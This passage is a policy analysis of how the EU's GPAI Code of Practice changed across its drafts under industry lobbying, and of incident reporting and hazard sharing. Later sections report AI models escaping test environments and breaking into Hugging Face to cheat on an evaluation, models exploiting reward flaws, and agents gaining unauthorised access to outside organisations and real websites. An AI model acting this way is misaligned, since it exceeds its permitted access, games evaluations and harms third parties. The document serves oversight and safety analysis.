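Providers had better access to the Chairs than anyone else, but that matters only if it changed the Code. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, the two campaign groups that investigated the drafting, concluded in April 2025 that technology companies had "weakened the rules around advanced AI", according to Euronews. The three drafts and the final Code are public, so anyone can compare them.

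Companies lobbied hard on the list of systemic risks, on outside evaluation of models and on copyright. The table follows one disputed point from each.

| Disputed point | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final Code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale discrimination | One of six named systemic risks | One of five | Off the main list, for "potential consideration" | An example to consider when looking for further risks |
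| Outside evaluation before release | "Sufficient" independent testing | Required in two cases | Required, with exceptions | Required, with exceptions |
| Training data collected by someone else | "Reasonable" checks before a contract | Assurances from the supplier, and sampling if these fall short | Efforts to learn whether the collector respected opt-outs | No specific measure |

### The list of systemic risks

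Providers of the most capable models must assess every systemic risk the Code names, so a risk removed from the list may go unexamined. The European Commission's first draft named six: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, automated AI research, manipulation, and "large-scale discrimination". Signatories "may" also identify others, such as large-scale surveillance.

In the European Commission's second draft, the list of risks fell to five only because the Chairs had merged automated AI research into loss of human oversight. They kept discrimination on the list and gave the example of models that help make important decisions about large numbers of people. Below the main list, they added a second group of "additional risks for consideration", which covered privacy, child sexual abuse material, the environment and much else.

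Critics attacked this second group for creating a hierarchy. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19 told the campaign groups that providers could treat the lower tier as optional. The second draft was slightly stricter than the first on this point, though. Signatories now had to "commit to considering" further risks, where the first draft had used only "may". The main danger of a lower tier was that the Chairs could later move a risk into it.

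The third draft took discrimination off the main list of risks. A provider had to examine it only if the risk was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's most advanced capabilities. Van der Geest objected that providers would decide for themselves what was foreseeable. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, Google and Microsoft had each sent EU governments a confidential paper arguing, in identical wording, that "large-scale, illegal discrimination" belonged among the optional risks.

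The companies had a respectable legal argument. The AI Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of these models. Help with designing a pathogen fits that definition well, because weaker models can't give much, but discrimination fits it less well, because even a simple program trained on biased hiring records can discriminate. The Chairs had also said they preferred risks that a model's provider could assess. When a bank uses a model to screen loan applicants, the bank decides what information to give it and what to do with the answer, and the provider may know neither.

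The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, replied in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that the most capable models are likely to underlie a wide range of applications, and so multiply existing risks. One biased model behind a thousand hiring tools could do more harm than any single biased tool. The Act's definition of systemic risk also covers damage to fundamental rights. The Act therefore allowed but did not require the Chairs to remove discrimination from the main list, and they chose the reading that placed fewer demands on providers.

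The final *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) restored some of what the third draft had removed. It names four systemic risks that every signatory must assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also search for other systemic risks across five broad types, including risks to fundamental rights, for which the examples include discrimination and privacy. But a provider can still conclude that discrimination is not a systemic risk of its model, so on this point the Code became weaker over the course of drafting.

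The Chairs did not accept the same argument about manipulation, and kept it on the main list. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an unsigned paper in the German parliament's lobby register, had asked them to remove it as well, on the grounds that manipulation depends mostly on how other companies build a model into their products and that the AI Act already bans manipulative techniques.

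Companies also disagreed about which risks should be on the list. Hugging Face, which hosts openly available AI models and was on the invitation list for the provider workshops, had objected to the choice of risks since the first draft. In its publication *EU AI Act*, Hugging Face said companies should be able to focus on more immediate concerns instead of trying to predict the technology years ahead.

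### Outside evaluation of models

An outside evaluator makes it harder for a company to withhold a worrying result such as the one from Boeing's 2012 simulator test. The first draft of the Code therefore required signatories to "ensure sufficient independent expert testing before deployment". It did not define "sufficient", and the Chairs asked participants what would make an evaluator suitable.

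The second draft addressed much of this. For each risk, a provider needed outside assessors if it could not show that its model added no risk beyond that of models already on the market, or if it lacked the expertise to assess the risk itself. The assessors had to have relevant expertise, good information security and enough independence. A provider that searched in good faith and found nobody suitable could use its own staff and explain why.

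This is the best-documented change in the Code, because the Chairs recorded who had asked for what. Some participants wanted a stricter requirement and others wanted it to be voluntary. Providers said there were still few qualified evaluators and feared "a de facto pre-approval regime", in which they could not release a model without an assessor's consent. The Chairs kept the requirement but limited it to the two cases. They also let providers disagree with the assessors' conclusions, as long as the providers said so in their report to the AI Office. The new requirement was narrower than the one in the first draft but much harder to evade, since under the first draft a provider could have called almost any amount of testing "sufficient".

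Companies went on trying to make outside evaluation voluntary. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, another unsigned paper in the German register, warned that mandatory assessments could expose intellectual property and create bottlenecks. After the third draft kept the requirement, *Key Considerations* proposed that the Code should only encourage outside assessment, and only when three conditions held together. The difference is easiest to see side by side, where A means that the model may add new risk, B that the provider lacks expertise, and C that it can find a qualified assessor:

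second draft: required if (A or B) and C

lobby paper: encouraged if A and B and C

Suppose a large provider with its own biosecurity team builds a model that may give more help with pathogens than any earlier one. The second draft would have required an outside assessment, while the lobby paper's version would not even have encouraged one. Large companies have the most in-house experts, so the lobby paper's proposal would have exempted the providers whose models are most likely to be dangerous.

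The paper's better argument was again legal. The preamble to the AI Act mentions internal or external testing, which suggests that providers may choose between them. The think tank interface (2025) took the opposite side in March 2025. It called the question "fiercely contested" and argued that strict outside assessment protects the integrity of a company's safety work and gives the public some assurance.

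The Chairs kept the requirement in the final chapter. A provider must have qualified outsiders evaluate a model before release unless the model is similarly safe to one already assessed, or the provider cannot find a qualified evaluator after a proper search. Both exceptions depend at first on the provider's judgement, so a company could apply them too broadly. But companies had asked for a voluntary measure and did not get one. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the safety chapter as a whole sets a standard "far beyond current industry practices".

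Companies had more success opposing the performance indicators in the second draft. One would have measured whether outside researchers got access to a released model within 30 days of asking. The *Summary* complained that such indicators would create perverse incentives. The European Commission's third draft contained none, and the Chairs said they had sharpened the reporting duties instead. Outsiders could easily have checked a 30-day target, so dropping it was a loss, although the Chairs had always described the indicators as preliminary.

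*Key Considerations* also asked the Chairs to make near-miss reporting voluntary. The first draft had required it, and the second had only encouraged it. The paper's concern about clarity was reasonable, since an AI near miss is harder to define than two aircraft passing too close. But aviation's shared analysis now relies largely on events in which nobody was hurt, and a regulator that hears only about confirmed incidents has to wait until harm has occurred.

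### Copyright

Copyright drew the most lobbying. The lobby group Business Europe called the copyright chapter "make or break" in a paper it submitted to a Swedish ministry. Someone who worked on the Code for a non-profit told the campaign groups that companies' resistance to outside evaluation was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright".

EU law lets companies copy works for computer analysis if they have lawful access to them and the owner has not reserved that right. Website owners often reserve it through robots.txt, a file that lists the pages automated crawlers should not visit. All four texts require signatories to respect robots.txt when they collect data themselves. The larger disputes were about data that signatories did not collect themselves, about pirate sites, and about what a model may reproduce.

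**Data collected by someone else.** The first draft required "reasonable copyright due diligence" before a provider signed a contract for a dataset. The second required the provider to seek assurances from the supplier, check whether they were plausible and, if they were inadequate, examine a random sample of the data. The European Commission's third draft reduced this to "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" on whether the crawlers that had collected the data obeyed robots.txt.

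Corporate Europe Observatory says Meta trained its Llama 3 model on LibGen, a collection of 7.5 million pirated books. Under the second draft, a provider that acquired such a dataset without good assurances would have had to look at a sample, and would soon have found pirated books. Under the third, it would have had to ask about robots.txt, which would not have told it whether the books were pirated. The final Code has no equivalent measure. According to Digital Watch's *GPAI Code of Practice creates legal uncertainty for non-signatories*, lawyers at William Fry found the final copyright rules stricter overall but without safeguards against the misuse of data from third parties.

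The first draft committed signatories to taking reasonable measures to exclude pirated sources, for instance by using a Commission watch list. The second referred to "widely known" pirate sites, and the third only to sites that a European court or public authority had recognised as such. The Swedish rights-holders' group Rättighetsalliansen objected in *Code of practice for general-purpose AI, third draft* that AI companies could scrape every other pirate site while court cases dragged on. The third draft did cover fewer sites, but a company can check an official list, whereas people may disagree about which sites are widely known. The final version kept the third draft's test and made exclusion a firm duty rather than a matter of reasonable efforts.

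Google and Microsoft complained that some of the second draft's measures would "reverse the burden of proof". One measure that companies disliked called for "reasonable and proportionate efforts" to ensure lawful access to protected works. The third draft replaced it with a commitment not to get around technical barriers such as paywalls. The new commitment covers fewer situations, but it is a flat prohibition, so it is easier to tell whether a company has broken it. Companies wanted the change, but the new wording is probably also better drafted. Wolters Kluwer's *Second and Third drafts of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) suggests that the change may be an improvement.

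A model can memorise parts of its training data and repeat them. Signatories would have made "best efforts" to prevent this under the second draft, and "reasonable efforts" to reduce it under the third. The final Code is stronger than either draft because signatories commit to technical safeguards against output that infringes copyright.

The third draft kept the ban on "copyright-infringing uses of the model" as a term that providers must put in their conditions of use, and exempted only openly licensed models. Corporate Europe Observatory wrongly reports that a promise of reasonable efforts replaced this ban. That promise replaced the measure on memorisation.

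The group's broader claim that obligations became encouragements does hold for transparency. The second draft committed signatories to publish a summary of their copyright policy, while the third and final texts only encourage them to. Rights-holders could also no longer use the Code's complaints procedure to report unauthorised use of a particular work, only a breach of the Code's commitments. But the procedure now covered small companies, which the second draft had exempted.

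The user-rights group COMMUNIA called the result "a mixed bag" in *3rd draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) and thought it showed that transparency was unwanted. Nina George of the European Writers' Council had wanted providers to disclose every work they had used, because authors otherwise cannot complain or check whether a company respected their opt-out. None of the drafts included this.

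The Chairs responsible for copyright wrote that the third draft kept the core of the earlier ones "in a simplified and clearer form". The law firm Slaughter and May largely agreed in *Copyright and the third draft of the EU GPAI Code*, though it noted that the draft had lost some performance indicators. "Simplified" fairly describes most of the changes, but not the one on third-party data, where a check on the data itself became a question about crawlers. The Chairs' note lists which old measure became which new one but does not explain that change.

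Lobbying does not fully explain this change either. The *Summary* asked for due diligence to be subject to "reasonable efforts". The second draft already used almost those words, so the Chairs went further than the paper had asked.

### The evidence for privileged access, and its gaps

The campaign groups' investigation draws on confidential lobby papers and interviews with insiders. Its strongest evidence is that Google and Microsoft asked for a specific change on discrimination in the same words, and the next draft contained it. The matching words show that the companies either coordinated or copied from a common source, such as a trade association, but not that they persuaded the Chairs. The papers went to national governments, and the investigation has no document or testimony from a Chair explaining the decision.

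Many of the interviewees were anonymous, which is understandable but makes their accounts hard to check. The investigation also focuses on requests that succeeded. Companies made many requests, so some would have matched later changes even if the Chairs had ignored all of them. The investigation came out more than two months before the final Code, so it could not cover what the Chairs kept or restored.

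A month earlier, members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act, including Brando Benifei, one of the lead negotiators, had written to Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen to express "grave concern". According to ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025), they thought the drafts watered down the Act. Fortune (2025) reported that they feared lobbying by US companies and pressure from the Trump administration. They knew what Parliament had meant to agree to, but they were also defending their own side's reading of a compromise. Their letter is stronger evidence about the text than about who caused the changes.

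Reporters Without Borders, which had wanted the Code to deal with deepfakes, propaganda and false information, walked out of the process. Other organisations considered leaving but feared that the Code would become weaker without them. One representative told the campaign groups that staying let the organisers "rubber stamp" the result. Withdrawing can mean that an organisation thought it had little influence, but it may also have lost a fair argument.

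In June 2025, Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* reported the campaign groups' complaint to the European Ombudsman about the contractors' alleged conflicts of interest. A finding in the groups' favour would concern how the Commission chose and checked its contractors, but would not show that a contractor had altered a provision.

The Commission and the AI Office did not answer the groups' questions before the investigation appeared. In the second draft, the Chairs had written that they sought compromises between providers, civil society and others. Their explanation of the change to outside evaluation supports this account, since it sets out both sides' objections. In its reply, Google in effect repeated its earlier complaint that other participants outnumbered model developers.

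The charge by Nemitz and Oueslati that a few US companies had exclusive access to the late text is easier to test. If those companies had used that access to weaken the rules, the final Code should be weaker than the third draft. On most of the points compared here, it is the same or stronger. It kept the provisions on outside evaluation and manipulation, partly restored those on fundamental rights, and tightened those on pirate sites and infringing output. Only the loss of the measure on third-party data fits the charge. However, this comparison can't detect changes made and reversed between March and July, when the Chairs published nothing. They may have written a stricter version in the spring and softened it after companies objected.

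### Meta's refusal and pressure from Washington

Some companies thought the Code was much too strict even after the changes. In a confidential paper on the second draft, Meta called it "regulatory overreach" and a significant threat to AI innovation in the EU. Its chief lobbyist said the company would not sign without major changes. On 18 July 2025, eight days after the final Code appeared, Meta announced it would not sign. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act.

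Meta's refusal to sign is limited evidence that the Chairs did not simply write what the largest companies wanted, because those companies wanted different things. Meta releases some models openly and cannot then monitor or withdraw them, so some safety measures may have been harder for it than for OpenAI or Google, which both signed. A company can also help weaken a text and still reject it because it hoped for more concessions. xAI signed only the safety chapter, which suggests that the copyright or transparency rules still contained requirements it did not want to accept.

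The threat not to sign probably had more effect than the refusal. A civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the drafters would give the big providers just enough to get their signatures. This is an outsider's plausible guess about the Chairs' motives.

The US government also wanted weaker rules. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that European regulation could kill AI. The same month, the Trump administration threatened tariffs on countries that taxed or fined American technology companies. In late April the US Mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter opposing the Code. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, which cites Bloomberg, the Mission called the Code too burdensome and pressed for a pause in implementing the AI Act.

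The April letter cannot have influenced the third draft, which came out in March, and most of the disputed provisions did not become weaker after that draft. The February threats came early enough to influence the third draft, but no public evidence connects them to a particular change. They may have affected the Commission more than the Chairs. In February, about a week after Meta and Google criticised the Code, Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, promised that it would not create "any extra burden".

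Her promise also suggests another explanation for the weaker provisions. The Commission had made competitiveness a priority and was cutting regulation in several fields. If the AI Office passed that preference on to the Chairs in its legal advice, the text could have moved towards industry's position without any company persuading a Chair. The change would then reflect the Commission's own political choice, unless lobbying had led to that choice.

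### What lobbying on the AI Act had already decided

Companies had lobbied on the AI Act long before drafting of the Code began. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) found that they had disproportionate and often top-level access to EU officials in 2023, and concluded that they had largely prevented new requirements for the models behind products like ChatGPT. That conclusion was premature, because the report appeared in November and the main negotiation ended in December. The finished Act does require providers to assess and reduce systemic risks. But negotiators left most of the detail to a voluntary code, and the campaign groups blame lobbying for that too.

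This earlier influence matters because the Chairs could not add duties that the Act did not support. Companies used the Act's wording in all three disputes. They cited the definition of systemic risk when they wanted discrimination removed from the list, and the choice between internal and external testing when they opposed mandatory evaluation. The *Summary* complained about provisions that lawmakers had "debated and rejected" during the legislative process. On copyright, the Act requires a policy to comply with the law but hardly describes what the policy should contain.

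A company that secured favourable wording in 2023 could therefore present its position in 2025 as respect for the law. If the Chairs accepted that argument because the Act did support it, any capture took place in the legislature. The members of Parliament who wrote to Virkkunen thought the drafts went below what the Act required, while the companies thought they went above it. Objections from both sides do not prove that the Chairs found the right balance, since one side may have been wrong.

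### Which change looks most like capture

The requirement for outside evaluation shows the least evidence of capture by industry. Providers opposed it in every round, had a reasonable legal argument and could threaten not to sign, but they failed to make it voluntary. The Chairs also published their reasons for the limits they added to it.

The strongest evidence that industry shaped the text comes from the copyright chapter's rule on third-party data. Companies objected to the checks in the second draft, and the Chairs first narrowed them and then dropped them. The Act did not require the Chairs to drop them. The change did not make the text clearer for providers, who now have no guidance on a common way of obtaining training data, and authors lost a check they cannot carry out themselves. The rest of the chapter is much weaker evidence, since several of its final rules are firmer than the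 ones companies opposed in March.

The removal of discrimination matches the lobby papers more closely than anything found on copyright does, but the Act's definition gave the Chairs a reason to remove it even without lobbying.

The deletion of the third-party data rule could also have an innocent explanation. Sampling huge datasets is expensive, especially for small companies, and copyright law still applies to providers whatever the Code leaves out. The Chairs may have decided to leave the problem to the courts. The minutes of the provider workshops, which the AI Office had promised to share, could show whether a company asked for the deletion and what reason it gave.

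## What the Code's signatories report, and whether hazards are shared among them

Signatories with the most capable models have to send the AI Office their safety plans, an assessment of each new model and reports of serious incidents. Hardly any of this information reaches other companies, whereas airlines learn from each other's flights through ASIAS.

### Who has signed

Euronews counted 26 companies among the first signatories in August 2025. By September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 that had signed all three chapters, and it did not explain the drop. The 21 include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and smaller companies such as Aleph Alpha and Black Forest Labs.

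xAI, which signed only the safety and security chapter, has to prove in some other way that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. Meta has still not signed. TechInformed noticed in 2025 that no company based in China had signed, and the best-known Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, were still missing from the list a year later.

Only some of the Code's 21 signatories have systemic risks to report. Most make smaller or more specialised models, and the Chairs wrote the safety chapter for only 5 to 15 providers. Any pool of safety data built on the Code would start with perhaps half a dozen large contributors and lack Meta and the Chinese developers.

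### What each company has to send, and who sees it

The first document is the safety framework, a company's standing plan for managing systemic risk. It defines levels of risk, explains which the company considers acceptable, and estimates when the company's models will reach the next level. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires a company to confirm its framework at least two weeks before putting a model on the market and to reassess it at least once a year.

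The model report describes a single model and explains how the company assessed and reduced the model's risks. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) points out that the AI Office must have this report before the model goes on the market.

A company must also report serious incidents. The Code allows two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. These periods start when the company becomes aware of the incident.

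| Information | Who sees it | Deadline | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | AI Office, unredacted | Five business days after the company confirms it or an update | Article 78 of the AI Act |
| Model report | AI Office | Before the model goes on the market | Article 78 |
| Serious-incident report | AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | First report in 2 to 15 days, updates every four weeks, final report within 60 days of resolution | Article 78 |
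| Summary of a framework or model report | The public | No fixed date | The company may remove sensitive material |
| Records of near misses | The company | None | The company decides |

Article 78 requires officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. A rival developer, a university or a company harmed in an incident therefore has no right to see the reports. The public gets summaries only when publishing them is necessary to reduce risk. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* notes an exemption for models that qualify as "similarly safe or safer" than others.

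The incident reports could be very useful to analysts, who could look for recurring causes if several companies' reports were combined in one file. According to the Future of Life Institute's (2025) summary, each report must include a timeline, the chain of events, the model's role in them, the harm, the corrective action and a root cause analysis. CAST's teams extracted similar information from accident reports.

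The AI Office can also use what it receives to enforce the law. ASIAS forbids punitive use of its data, whereas the Code offers companies only a statement that reporting an incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing". Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, thinks this statement makes it easier for a company to report an ambiguous event. It probably helps a little, but a company that reports a breach may still be giving the AI Office the evidence to fine it.

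### Near misses stay inside the company

The Code requires companies to consider near misses, but not to report them. Hennis found that it mentions them in three places, which apply when a company looks for systemic risks, when it decides whether its framework is still adequate, and when it decides whether a model report needs updating.

In two of these places the Code also covers near misses involving "similar models", which can include other companies' models. A company can search for these near misses in news reports and public incident databases, but those contain only what somebody has disclosed, so it can hardly learn from one that a rival keeps secret.

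The Code does give the AI Office one way to pass warnings between companies. Signatories must consider relevant information that the AI Office or its Scientific Panel gives them, directly or by publishing it. The AI Office could therefore remove the identifying details from one company's report and send a warning to all the others, who would have to consider it. This would not require changing the Code. No such warning appears to have become public.

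### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had left a sealed test environment and broken into the systems of the model-hosting company Hugging Face. Faegre Drinker's *Artificial Intelligence Briefing* identifies the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model. OpenAI had been testing their hacking skills, and *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that they broke in to cheat on the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes most of the intrusion to the unreleased model and calls the intrusion the most severe activity of this kind the company has found.

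*OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an internal OpenAI team noticed in late May that models under test were reaching the open internet. A monitoring tool raised another alarm on 27 June, and the on-call staff decided that the evaluation could continue. OpenAI later conceded that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. As at Washington's airport, the organisation running the operation already had the warning in its own records.

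The company also found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. Other developers need to know this more than any detail of the break-in, because they may be training their own models in similar ways. The same summer, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Two leading developers had similar accidents within weeks of each other, so the causes may well lie in methods that much of the industry uses. In aviation, a possible shared cause like this would be an obvious subject for a CAST team.

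In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared OpenAI's technical report on the incident with one by two outside groups, METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. He found the outside report far more revealing, partly because OpenAI's contained almost none of the models' own reasoning. The outside report was the closest thing to an independent accident investigation, but METR can't demand evidence as the NTSB can, and it presumably relied on access that OpenAI chose to give.

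SoftwareReviews' *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, also asked OpenAI to publish the records of what the agents had done. He wanted the law to require companies, after any cyber incident, to disclose the instructions given to agents and the steps the agents took.

### What the AI Office had been told

Brando Benifei, who had helped negotiate the AI Act for Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from "a company blog post". Chinese business reporter 高 (2026) quotes the remark in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* and adds that Benifei wanted the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

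He appears to have been wrong about the AI Office. *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies* quotes a Commission official who told reporters on 31 July that both providers had informed the Commission before the incidents became public. That article is unsigned and would be weak evidence on its own, but Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* also reports that OpenAI notified the AI Office of the Hugging Face break-in. The official did not say when OpenAI informed the Commission, so it remains unclear from the remark whether OpenAI met the five-day limit.

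The complaint makes more sense as a description of Parliament's situation. The notification was confidential, so a member of Parliament could easily have known nothing about it until OpenAI published its post. Even when confidential reporting works as designed, it can leave elected representatives unable to judge whether the regulator is doing its job.

In September a Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no incident report about its agents' use of RubyGems, a public software registry, in May. Independent security researchers made the episode public and alleged that the agents had looked for weaknesses to exploit. OpenAI said the agents had carried out harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the allegation.

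Sources conflict on whether OpenAI filed a serious-incident report about a third episode, in which its agents used a German-language website as a message board. Hennis wrote on 8 September that OpenAI had filed one, but Euractiv wrote ten days later that it had not. Euractiv is more likely to be right, because it had asked the Commission about OpenAI's reporting, and Hennis may have mistaken the Hugging Face report for one about the website.

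OpenAI may have been within its rights. The Act's definition of a serious incident requires serious harm, and Hennis himself struggled to fit agents chatting on a dormant website into it. But the website and RubyGems episodes and the first escape that OpenAI's staff noticed all happened in the spring. A regulator that had heard about all three in June could have asked how OpenAI was containing its test models, weeks before the break-in. The first draft of the Code would have made companies report near misses, and these events are the best evidence so far that dropping that duty was a mistake. The pattern is easier to see in hindsight, though, and the AI Office might have missed it among many trivial reports.

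### Whether the rules cover a model still in testing

The EU's reporting rules apply to companies that put models on the EU market. The model that did most of the damage was not on the market, so Constantin thinks the rules may not cover it. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the same doubt about models that escape from a test environment.

Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be. GPT-5.6 Sol's involvement probably makes it easier to argue that the incident was reportable, since OpenAI had already released that model. If an unreleased model had acted alone, OpenAI would have had a stronger argument for not reporting the incident.

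The Code's wording suggests wider coverage, since signatories accept that they should assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, including development before release. But the Code cannot extend the Act's legal duties, so a company could still contest a fine.

American law has a similar gap. LawAI, a legal research group, examined a list of four kinds of reportable incident and concluded that three did not cover the Hugging Face break-in. The fourth applies only when a model deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and LawAI doubted that the break-in met every part of that test. Lawmakers wrote these definitions with disasters in mind, but the failures AI developers can learn most from may be ones that hurt nobody.

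### Whether cooperation has authority and expertise behind it

For the first year the AI Office depended largely on companies' goodwill. According to The EU AI Act Newsletter, its main tool was discussing compliance with them, and it intends to continue these discussions while keeping its formal powers in reserve. This approach has limits. iTnews' *EU says OpenAI offers to open access to cyber security model* reports that in May 2026 OpenAI offered the EU access to a model with strong cybersecurity skills, but the Commission could not say whether Anthropic would offer access to its own.

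The AI Office's formal powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Wilson Sonsini notes that in serious cases the office can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. On 24 August it sent its first formal requests for information, which included extra questions about systemic risk for providers of the most capable models. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, describes the office's earlier supervision as "very cooperative".

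The EU AI Office sent requests related to the summer's incidents to OpenAI and Anthropic after judging the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays Euronews's reporting. The questions concerned security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen announced the requests in October.

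This is how authority ought to support cooperation. The companies disclosed what they chose to, and the AI Office found the disclosures inadequate and then used a power the companies could not ignore. By contrast, the FAA supervisor at Southwest accepted the airline's account and closed the case. It is too early to say whether the AI Office will do better, because it has announced no finding against either company.

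Expertise is the weaker part. Stan puts the unit that evaluates models at 36 people. If the safety chapter covers between 5 and 15 providers, that is:

36 ÷ 15 = 2.4 people per provider, or 36 ÷ 5 = 7.2

The FAA had about 45 people overseeing Boeing's delegated unit alone, and they still did not know enough about MCAS. The comparison is rough because certifying an airliner involves far more paperwork than a model report. But AI models change much faster than airliners, and a few people per company will struggle to check a developer's claims about each new release. The AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to help with testing, and can also draw on its Scientific Panel.

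### What the Code borrows from other industries

In October 2026 the Commission published a report on who inside a company should be responsible for risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets a commitment in the Code that divides the work into four roles:

- risk oversight: supervising how the company manages systemic risk
- risk ownership: managing particular risks
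- risk support and monitoring: helping the owners and checking on their work
- risk assurance: giving an independent internal view of whether the system works

The report relates these roles to best practice in other safety-critical industries and gives companies a checklist. Companies must also give the people in these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a healthy attitude to risk.

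The events at OpenAI show why this is useful. The New York Times reported that two employees had warned executives, months before the break-in, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to the newspaper's summary, reproduced in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026), the executives replied that testing had to go ahead quickly so that the models could come out on time. If the account is right, someone with clear responsibility for risk and enough authority to delay a release might have made a difference.

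But each company runs this kind of checklist for itself, as each airline runs its own safety management system, and the checklist gives companies no way to learn from one another. Boeing, too, employed people to give independent assurance, and its managers put pressure on some of them.

The AI Office's confidential reporting channel helps workers who believe their company is breaking the law. It is less suitable for workers who have made an honest mistake or noticed something odd that breaks no rule. ASIAS gets much of its value from such reports.

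### Looking for an equivalent of ASIAS

The signatories' taskforce brings the right parties together, since the AI Office chairs it and BABL AI's *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce* reports that most signatories have joined. But its remit does not include pooling incidents, and its members are companies, so workers and outside researchers have no seats.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, comes closer to aviation's sharing of hazards. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in their most advanced models. Competitors therefore exchange information about hazards, including Meta, which has not signed the Code. But the information goes to member companies, and no regulator or union helps run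 the exchange. The public cannot tell how much the members share or whether anyone acts on it.

In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic also ran safety evaluations on each other's public models, hoping to find problems that their own tests had missed (Bloomberg Law, *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety*, 2025). Both published their findings, so outside researchers could use them. This was a single exercise between two companies, and it excluded unreleased models, which are the most likely to cause an accident during testing.

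National institutes have the broadest technical view. The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart test models from several companies, often before release, under voluntary agreements. An institute that sees the same weakness in two companies' models can recognise a common hazard, much as MITRE can with airline data. The institutes also belong to an international network, in which the AI Office represents the EU. Under the Code, signatories are to consider what the network communicates if the AI Office has endorsed it for that purpose.

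Outside testing has already produced findings worth pooling. SoftwareReviews describes two outside evaluations of OpenAI models, at least one in the UK, in which a model went beyond its intended limits. In one, the model attacked a real website that matched a fictional target. Both incidents began with weak boundaries around the test and unclear rules about when to stop. Any developer that runs such tests could make the same mistakes.

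However, the institutes can publish only what companies and governments allow. In August 2026 the White House and leading AI companies agreed on a voluntary framework for government review of the companies' most advanced models. Fortune (2026) reported that the administration did not plan to publish the framework. European regulators, AI workers and independent researchers therefore cannot tell what information it produces or whether they will receive any of it.

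Each of these arrangements has part of what ASIAS has. A regulator takes part in the taskforce but not in the Forum, though of the two only the Forum has hazard data. The institutes have expertise but only some of the companies' records. None of them gives workers' organisations a formal role.

### Competition law, trade secrets and security

EU competition law prohibits agreements between companies that restrict competition, and exchanging sensitive commercial information can count as such an agreement. A developer would take a legal risk by telling rivals when it planned to release a model, or by agreeing with them to hold one back. Reports of past failures are safer to exchange, but they can reveal what a company is building. Lawyers may advise a company to share nothing when it is unclear whether the law allows an exchange.

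This problem looks manageable. Airlines also compete with each other, and ASIAS handles this by having MITRE hold the raw data. The AI Office is part of the Commission, which also enforces EU competition law, so the Commission is well placed to explain what developers may share. Euractiv reported that in September 2026 the heads of several leading developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed to strengthen their safety work after Anthropic's chief executive called for coordination on standards. A public commitment like this would be more useful if companies knew how far they could legally coordinate.

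Trade secrets are a harder problem. An airline can describe a badly designed approach route without revealing anything that wins it customers. An AI developer's failures often come from how it trained its model, and training methods are among its most valuable secrets. OpenAI's finding about rewards is useful to others because it concerns training. The Code encourages signatories to share evaluation methods and to make agreements on exchanging information about systemic risk, with protection for sensitive material, but does not require them to.

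Security concerns also limit sharing. A full account of a break-in can help someone repeat it, particularly before the affected companies have fixed the weaknesses. Sharing flight data rarely carries this risk. The operators of a shared pool would need to delay some details, restrict others to people who can fix the problem, and secure the pool well, since a collection of every developer's weaknesses would attract thieves and foreign intelligence services.

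### What a pooled incident database would need

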